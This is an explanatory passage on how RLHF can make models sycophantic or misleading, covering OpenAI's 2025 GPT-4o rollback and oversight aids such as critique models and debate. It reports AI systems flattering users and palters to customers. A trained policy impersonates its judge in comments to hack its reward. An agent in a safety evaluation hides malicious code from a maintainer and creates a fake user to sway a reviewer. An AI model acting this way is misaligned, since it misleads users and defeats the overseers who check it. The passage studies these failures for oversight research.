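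They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Half of the participants used an assistant trained on ratings given before the outcome was known, and half used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. Both assistants had 8 billion parameters and were trained with DPO, so there was no separate critic. Participants talked to the assistant through prewritten exchanges, decided whether to buy, and rated it from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

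| Assistant's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Value of the decision | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two assistants did not differ significantly. The difference was 0.05, well within chance for groups of about 100 people, and it favored the assistant that led people into worse purchases. For that assistant, the first rating had no significant correlation with the value of the decision. A team choosing which assistant to release would have needed the second rating to distinguish them.

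Much the same team studied these models further in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The team tested the 8-billion-parameter assistant on products that had the feature a customer wanted, products that lacked it, and products for which the information was missing. A language model then classified the assistant's claims.

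After training, the assistant claimed that the feature was present for 67.9% of the products that lacked it, up from 11.8%, and for 84.5% of those with missing information, up from 20.9%. For products that had the feature, the rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. If half of a shop's products have a feature, a customer who believed the assistant when it said a product had that feature would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards.

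The assistant had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its internal belief from the probability it gave to each option when they asked a multiple-choice question about the feature. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 with training. The assistant's beliefs about the products changed less than its willingness to report them, which is what one would expect if training had rewarded claims that please the customer.

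They also counted four kinds of misleading language, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. In the shop, all four became more common. The most harmful after training was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering in an answer reduced the value of the customer's decision by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards.

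Human raters deciding when to stop training would find it hard to catch paltering, because each statement is accurate when checked. Liang and colleagues tested o3-mini's labels in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. o3-mini matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but agreement among the participants was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a small panel of raters would give a very noisy signal about whether an assistant had begun to mislead its users in these ways.

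A language model produced the ratings used to train these assistants, so the results don't establish that real customers' ratings would have trained the same behavior into them. But the results from the 200 participants show that people can be as pleased as the simulated customers were, at least until they learn what they have bought.

### From the raters' preference to the policy

Raters and the critic plausibly share the error of overrating answers that agree with the user, since people like to have their opinions confirmed. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. They considered prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

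With a KL penalty of strength β, training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(C/β), where C is the critic's score, and rescales the results. Let p be the share of endorsing answers before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(C/β) among endorsing and correcting answers under the starting policy. The share of endorsing answers after training is then

p·m₁ / ( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ )

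The share of answers that endorse the belief grows if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. If the share starts at 20% and m₁ is three times m₀, it rises to 43%. If it starts at 0.1%, the same ratio raises it to just 0.3%. A policy that already gets the facts right almost every time is therefore harder to push into endorsing the belief.

The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so whether training raises or lowers the share of answers that endorse the belief can depend on how long it continues. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers endorse the belief, and every correcting answer scores 1. Among the endorsing answers, 95% score 0 and 5%, perhaps the most charming, score 4. Correcting answers therefore score higher on average. After light optimization (β = 2), the share of endorsing answers falls from 50% to 44%, and a team that tested for sycophancy at that point would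 conclude that training reduces it. With β = 1 the share rises to 58%, and with β = 0.5 to 95%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the critic's scores back to the raters. The relevant comparisons are those between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. If P is the probability that raters choose the endorsing answer, the bias is

B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over all such pairs

If raters' choices fit the reward model's logistic formula and the data is unlimited, the critic scores endorsing answers higher on average exactly when B is positive. When B is positive, light optimization against the critic increases sycophancy. B can be negative even if raters choose endorsing answers most of the time. For example, if they choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where it is outrageous, B is about −0.09 and the critic scores correcting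 answers higher on average.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, increasing n in best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on these questions and decreased it on the others.

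This is good evidence that existing critics often reward agreement with a mistake, though the prompts told the model which side to take, and its spontaneous answers might score differently. It doesn't show whether the critic's error came from biased raters or arose in the critic itself. To link the error to raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on their theorem and on an earlier study of human preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness.

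The source of the bias matters greatly for a stopping rule. Raters comparing checkpoints would notice the policy becoming more sycophantic and mark it down if only the critic favored agreement, but they will mark it up if they favor agreement too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. Public voting sites and the thumbs-up buttons in chat products both collect judgments this way. OpenAI had used such feedback in training the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025.

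### Errors that more time would reveal

Some of these mistakes came from haste. The people who established the correct answers for Wen's passages had the same text as the evaluators but no time limit. More and harder tests would have exposed the programs' errors. For errors of this kind, H approaches T as raters get more time. A team has only a few checkpoints to compare, so it can give raters far more than three minutes.

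Other mistakes came from missing information. Rereading the shop assistant's answers would not have told a customer that the television lacked 8K resolution, and people watching the robot hand needed a better view. Extra time may even do harm in these cases if it makes raters more confident in a verdict they can't check. They need to see the product, the source or the outcome, and some outcomes aren't known for years.

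A last group of errors is beyond the raters' understanding, such as a subtle flaw in an argument that no available expert can follow. Researchers can learn little about these errors from experiments, because to measure a false positive rate they must know which outputs are wrong, so they choose tasks where somebody can find out. In the model's terms, nobody can estimate s without some access to T. The measured rates therefore describe the easier cases, and there is no good reason to expect people to do better on the harder ones.

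Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, gave a much broader warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, Christiano and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score and not for genuinely helping people. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen is able to stop the US military.

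His example was an AI agent that treated human approval as an obstacle. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then hid this from the project's maintainer and created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. The agent tried to influence a reviewer's judgment directly, which goes well beyond the policies in these experiments, whose training only favored whatever their critics scored highly. One incident can't show that training on human ratings produced this behavior.

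Christiano's forecast is about much more than which checkpoint to choose, and the experiments on shared errors neither confirm nor refute it. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

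## A release decision in detail: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users who had tried the update liked it, but some of the company's own testers had doubts. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The fullest account of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

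### Training and review

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals at once. When choosing them, OpenAI considered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

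The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He suspects that rewarding those clicks encourages answers that mainly keep people engaged.

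OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on user preferences. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and how their choices fed into training. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people on a public comparison site liked them far more than OpenAI had expected. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

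OpenAI reviewed a new model in four ways before release. Offline evaluations scored its answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, personality and other areas. In spot checks, which OpenAI called "vibe checks," experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged whether its behavior fit the Model Spec. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users.

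Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety into A/B tests. The clear favorite was a version known internally as HH. Together, the two accounts give this picture of the evidence before launch:

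| Evidence | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert spot checks | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None |

Users liked the update, but testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

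### Release and rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential." OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the original prompt had told the model to match the user's "vibe." On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

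The previous version, known as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes a fault only if the fault arose after that checkpoint, and user preferences had shaped GPT-4o for much longer than a month.

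### How harmless changes can combine

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including the new reward signal, had each looked beneficial when tested alone but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal, but 3 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

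3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

The flattering answer scores higher only if w is above 25%. Suppose w starts at zero and three separate changes each raise it by 10 percentage points. Each change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.6 points behind. All three together put it 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to favor it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

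### Why the users' verdict could not reveal the fault

The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it shared that signal's bias towards flattery. This made it a poor check for sycophancy, as an example using Bayes' rule shows. Suppose 90% of updates are sound and 10% are sycophantic, and that users like 60% of the sound ones and 95% of the sycophantic ones. An update that users like then has an 85% chance of being sound, down from 90% before the test. The test can still catch problems that users have no reason to like, such as unhelpful answers.

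How often users came back was no better a check, because people may return as readily to a chatbot that flatters them as to one that helps them. The test was also too short to show how people's reactions change. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

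A dedicated sycophancy test would have measured the fault directly. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had such tests. But he suggests in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that if OpenAI had only compared HH with GG, the increase might have looked modest, because GG was already sycophantic.

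The expert testers had a standard to judge the model by. Under the Model Spec, as Fortune quotes it, the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time." Training on thumbs-up clicks could change the model and its A/B test results, but it could not change that standard, so the testers had a chance of noticing a fault that users enjoyed.

### How specific was the warning?

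The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In the Times investigation, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, says the team found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

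Both accounts could be partly true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test finding. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees may remember it as clearer than it was. The difference matters because a complaint about sycophancy is easy to follow up, while a complaint that the model feels off doesn't suggest what to test. To check for sycophancy, someone could have given HH and an older version a hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each praised them.

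### The case for overruling the testers

In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest miss was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that relying on such impressions "feels risky." He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. If a sound model has a 5% chance of looking bad on each of 100 independent checks, it will look bad on at least one 99.4% of the time, so a company that let any single bad sign stop a launch would almost never release anything.

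The weight that the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they complain about sound updates. Continuing the example, suppose testers complain about 80% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, regardless of whether users like them. An update that users like but testers complain about then has a 41% chance of being sycophantic. If testers instead complain about 60% of sound updates, the chance falls to 19%. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often earlier complaints had proved unfounded, and five major updates would be too few to estimate this rate well.

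Even at 19%, delaying the launch is worthwhile if releasing a sycophantic update does more than about four times the harm of delaying a sound one. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a sycophantic update would reach many people. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have done little harm. The testers' unease was a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what was wrong, though it may not have been a good reason to cancel the update.

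Another objection is that many users may have preferred the more agreeable model. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and Lambert asks whether the update might have been a better assistant for most purposes other than personal reflection and debate. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. The April release was therefore a mistake judged by the Model Spec and users' welfare, but perhaps not by what most users would have chosen.

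The main reason not to let users' preferences decide a release is that the model could harm them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries documented almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine needed hospital care. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't be the sole cause of most of these cases, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much AI contributes to such crises.

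### What OpenAI changed

In its account of May 2, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good
- give more weight to spot checks
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some models before release
- explain the known limitations of even small updates

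It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The sycophancy evaluation came first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5 in August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. The company also began measuring sycophancy during A/B tests. In a random sample of answers to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Such a test could have exposed the sycophancy in HH regardless of whether users liked the model.

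OpenAI also used a sycophancy score of this kind as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This probably reduced sycophancy, but as with any test used in training, a good score is then weaker evidence that the problem is fixed. Testing on real conversations helps show how the model handles unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't reveal flaws in the scoring method.

Later tests covered related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes using long simulated conversations to test for emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health problems. OpenAI also checked its online experiments for bad responses in these areas. The safety sections of this card and the one for the August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), give no separate score for sycophancy,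 though the company may still measure it internally.

The promise about known limitations is the easiest to check, and the August 2026 report does describe where an update to ChatGPT's models did worse than its predecessor. Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches, since system cards cover only models that OpenAI released.

The Journal report that Low reposted says OpenAI adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. But in December 2025, under pressure from Google, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top the public rankings. According to the report, he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

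In August 2026, OpenAI again had to weigh a worrying test result against reassuring online data. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke its safety policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model, noting that its online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the results differed.

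This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025, because the online experiments measured bad responses as well as approval. The simulations were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates overstate those in ordinary use. But online tests include few serious cases. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven of them, too few to show reliably whether a new model responds worse to such people.

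## Bringing the stopping judgment closer to the truth

Raters with better evidence should choose a stopping point closer to the best one. In the simple model of a shared error, raters who stop at the peak of their own ratings lose a fraction s² of the possible gain, where s is the rate at which training makes outputs more convincing without making them better. If s is 0.5, an aid that halves it cuts the loss from 25% to about 6%. An aid that only makes raters uniformly stricter doesn't change s.

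Most experiments on such aids measure how well people or models judge single outputs, so they can't show whether an aid reduces s. A few of the experiments described below followed a training run, but none had people use an aid to decide when to stop it.

### Checks against known answers

The simplest aid is a set of tasks whose correct answers the team knows. At each checkpoint the policy attempts these tasks, and raters judge its answers without seeing the solutions. The team can then calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. If it rises from one checkpoint to the next, the policy's mistakes are probably becoming more convincing.

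Suppose raters always accept 80% of correct answers. Then

approval = 0.8 × share correct + false positive rate × share wrong

and a run with invented numbers might go like this:

| Checkpoint | Correct | False positive rate | Approval | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 32% | 63% | 11% |
| 4 | 65% | 45% | 68% | 16% |
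| 5 | 62% | 60% | 72% | 23% |

Approval rises throughout, so a team that relied on it would keep checkpoint 5. The false positive rate jumps at checkpoint 4, so the team should stop there and go back to checkpoint 3. The rule has to tolerate small rises, because stopping at the first one would have kept checkpoint 2, although checkpoint 3 has more correct answers and fewer wrong answers that raters accept.

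For tasks whose answers the team knows, keeping the most accurate checkpoint is the better rule. The false positive rate matters for the policy's other work, where approval may be the only evidence. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are equally accurate on the known tasks, but approval is less reliable at checkpoint 4.

Detecting a rise from 32% to 45% takes about 216 wrong answers per checkpoint, by the formula for comparing two win rates. If 35% of the answers are wrong, the policy has to attempt about 620 tasks to produce that many. Raters also need to see correct answers, or they would learn to reject everything. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the check takes about 430 ratings, or 22 hours at three minutes per rating.

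The rate at which raters accept wrong answers can also rise because more of the policy's mistakes are on hard questions. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% to hard ones. If half of the policy's mistakes are on easy questions, the rate is 40%. If the policy then improves until only a quarter of its mistakes are on easy questions, the rate rises to 50%, although no mistake has become more convincing. A team can rule this out, as Wen and colleagues did, by counting only the questions that the policy got wrong at both checkpoints.

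Kirchner, Chen and colleagues came close to running this check in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding only correct answers. Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, with solutions taken from the start of training, step 3,000 and step 7,000. The model's later solutions were more often correct, but the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), says the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

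A program checked the answers in that run, so nothing rewarded the policy for persuading anyone. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors' overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones they couldn't follow. Kirchner and colleagues say they could have stopped at an earlier checkpoint with clearer solutions, but they knew of no principled way to choose one. Limiting the false positive rate would be one way, at least for guarding against accepted wrong solutions.

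Checking the final answer may not be enough to show that the work is good. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as bisection, a numerical search that closes in on the answer without any of the analysis the problem was meant to test. Three language models audited the same 300 solutions for shortcuts and flagged 26.4%, 25.8% and 46.4% of them. They also tended to miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve.

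Tasks with known answers provide a check that is independent of the critic, as long as the team keeps them out of training and the answers don't come from ordinary ratings. The main weakness is that these tasks may differ from the ones people care about. For summaries or advice, a team can instead ask people to plant errors in good outputs. This measures how careful the raters are, but it can't show that the policy has become more persuasive, because the policy didn't make the errors.

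### More time, more expertise and the sources

Reading time can determine whether a rater gets the answer right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading questions that most people got wrong with 45 seconds of access to the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The questions were chosen for this property, so they exaggerate how much extra time would help on an ordinary task.

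Extra time and some expertise may still not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to review programs containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

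Experts would need about 360 hours per checkpoint to do all 430 ratings in the example at 50 minutes each. They could save time by rechecking only a random sample of the outputs that ordinary raters accepted. In the invented run, 18% of accepted answers are wrong at checkpoint 3 and 31% at checkpoint 5. Detecting that difference takes about 150 expert checks per checkpoint, or 125 hours. This method also works for tasks without known answers, provided the experts can work out the correct answers themselves.

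Experts are most useful as an independent check if they didn't supply the critic's training data. The contractors who reviewed the planted bugs came from the same pool as the people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. Even with more time, they may prefer the style of answer that the critic scores highly.

### Written critiques by a model

Before a rater judges an output, a language model can read it and point out possible flaws for the rater to check. This model is called a critique model, and it is different from the critic that scores outputs during training.

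*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers looked for flaws in each summary, either alone or with eight suggestions from a critique model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had deliberately hidden. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, each plus or minus 5 percentage points.

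The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 73% of the objections that labelers made alone and 71% of those made with help. But labelers with help made more objections. The figures imply that valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. With help, labelers' average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The result for hidden flaws suggests that part of this extra severity was justified.

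Saunders and colleagues measured flaw-finding partly because an earlier experiment with comparisons had been harder to work with. Teams usually choose checkpoints by comparison, so the benefit may not fully carry over.

The critique model was not very independent either. The same network wrote both the summaries and the critiques, and had learned both tasks from the same pool of labelers. Saunders and colleagues expected this to help, since the critique model should be able to detect any mistake that the summarizer can. But sharing a network can't help with a mistake that the network doesn't detect. They also found signs that their models could detect flaws that the critiques left out, and no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

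McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs and compared critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained CriticGPT against it. Because CriticGPT is itself a policy trained against a learned critic, overoptimization could make its critiques more convincing than their accuracy warrants.

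On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but CriticGPT also produced many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone, and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training.

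The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with its critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased toward CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a false critique could have persuaded some reviewers.

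CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, and CriticGPT's reward model also learned from ChatGPT's comparison data. McAleese and colleagues warn that critiques may introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, because testing this by training with and without critiques was too expensive.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critiques on harder programming and logic problems, with weaker language models in place of human raters. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critique model's arguments lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two, its verdicts didn't improve overall. A single critique provided almost all of the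 benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

Critiques helped when the critique model was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judge mostly summarized the objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team can test for both conditions before training. It can give human raters answers already known to be right or wrong, then measure whether the critique model is more accurate than the raters working alone and whether the raters check its claims.

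### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and that answer is correct half of the time. Michael and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the judge hears only from an expert who may be wrong.

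Their debaters were people, many from a university debating team, who had read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. They could quote short passages to support their case. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods showed no difference.

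This test is of single answers, but if judges' errors are random, a judge who is right 84% of the time also needs half as many verdicts to detect a given difference in accuracy between checkpoints as one who is right 74% of the time.

Part of debate's benefit came from giving judges evidence they otherwise lacked. If a team can show raters the source, debate may add less. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used language models as judges and found that, on tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

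Later experiments used AI debaters with human judges who already held opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

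The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people. If the group was that size, a result this high would occur fairly often even if everyone guessed. Judges with 57.6% accuracy would need 20 times as many verdicts as judges with 84% accuracy to detect the same difference between checkpoints. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

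Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a cooperative alternative, in which the two advisers try to resolve their disagreement, beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse for two stronger ones.

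Debate also depends on someone noticing the flaw. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the debater on the correct side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. If their training rewarded them for pleasing human raters, they may also have learned to exploit the judge's habits.

### Debate during a training run

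Two studies followed debate through training, both with a model as the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measured each debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints and compared this with the judge's accuracy. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. The study trained its judge to be well calibrated because an earlier AI judge had agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

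In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a policy to solve hard math problems. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.) A weaker, frozen language model judged each solution and supplied the reward. In some runs the judge saw only the solution, and in others it also saw an objection from an opponent, played by the same policy. The opponent earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

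Without an opponent, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

For stopping, the flat curve after the peak matters more than the extra two points. Kenton and colleagues argue that without correct answers, nobody can tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint is best, so a method whose performance stays at its peak is valuable. Debate used this way reduces the harm from stopping late, though it doesn't improve the judgment of when to stop.

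The opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long objections, which the judge favored. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the opponent invented quotations, and adding a round of rebuttal made the judge more reliable. They describe another experiment from the same period in which accuracy rose but the opponent learned to fool the judge with false objections.

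Debate training was also slower, partly because half of each batch went to training the opponent. No people judged these debates, and human judges have different weaknesses from a small language model. Math also has clearer answers than most of the work that teams need people to rate.

### Training outputs to be easy to check

The remedies so far help the rater. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained the policy to write solutions that are easier to check. They used a prover-verifier game, in which a small verifier model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In its helpful role, a much larger policy is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role, for wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

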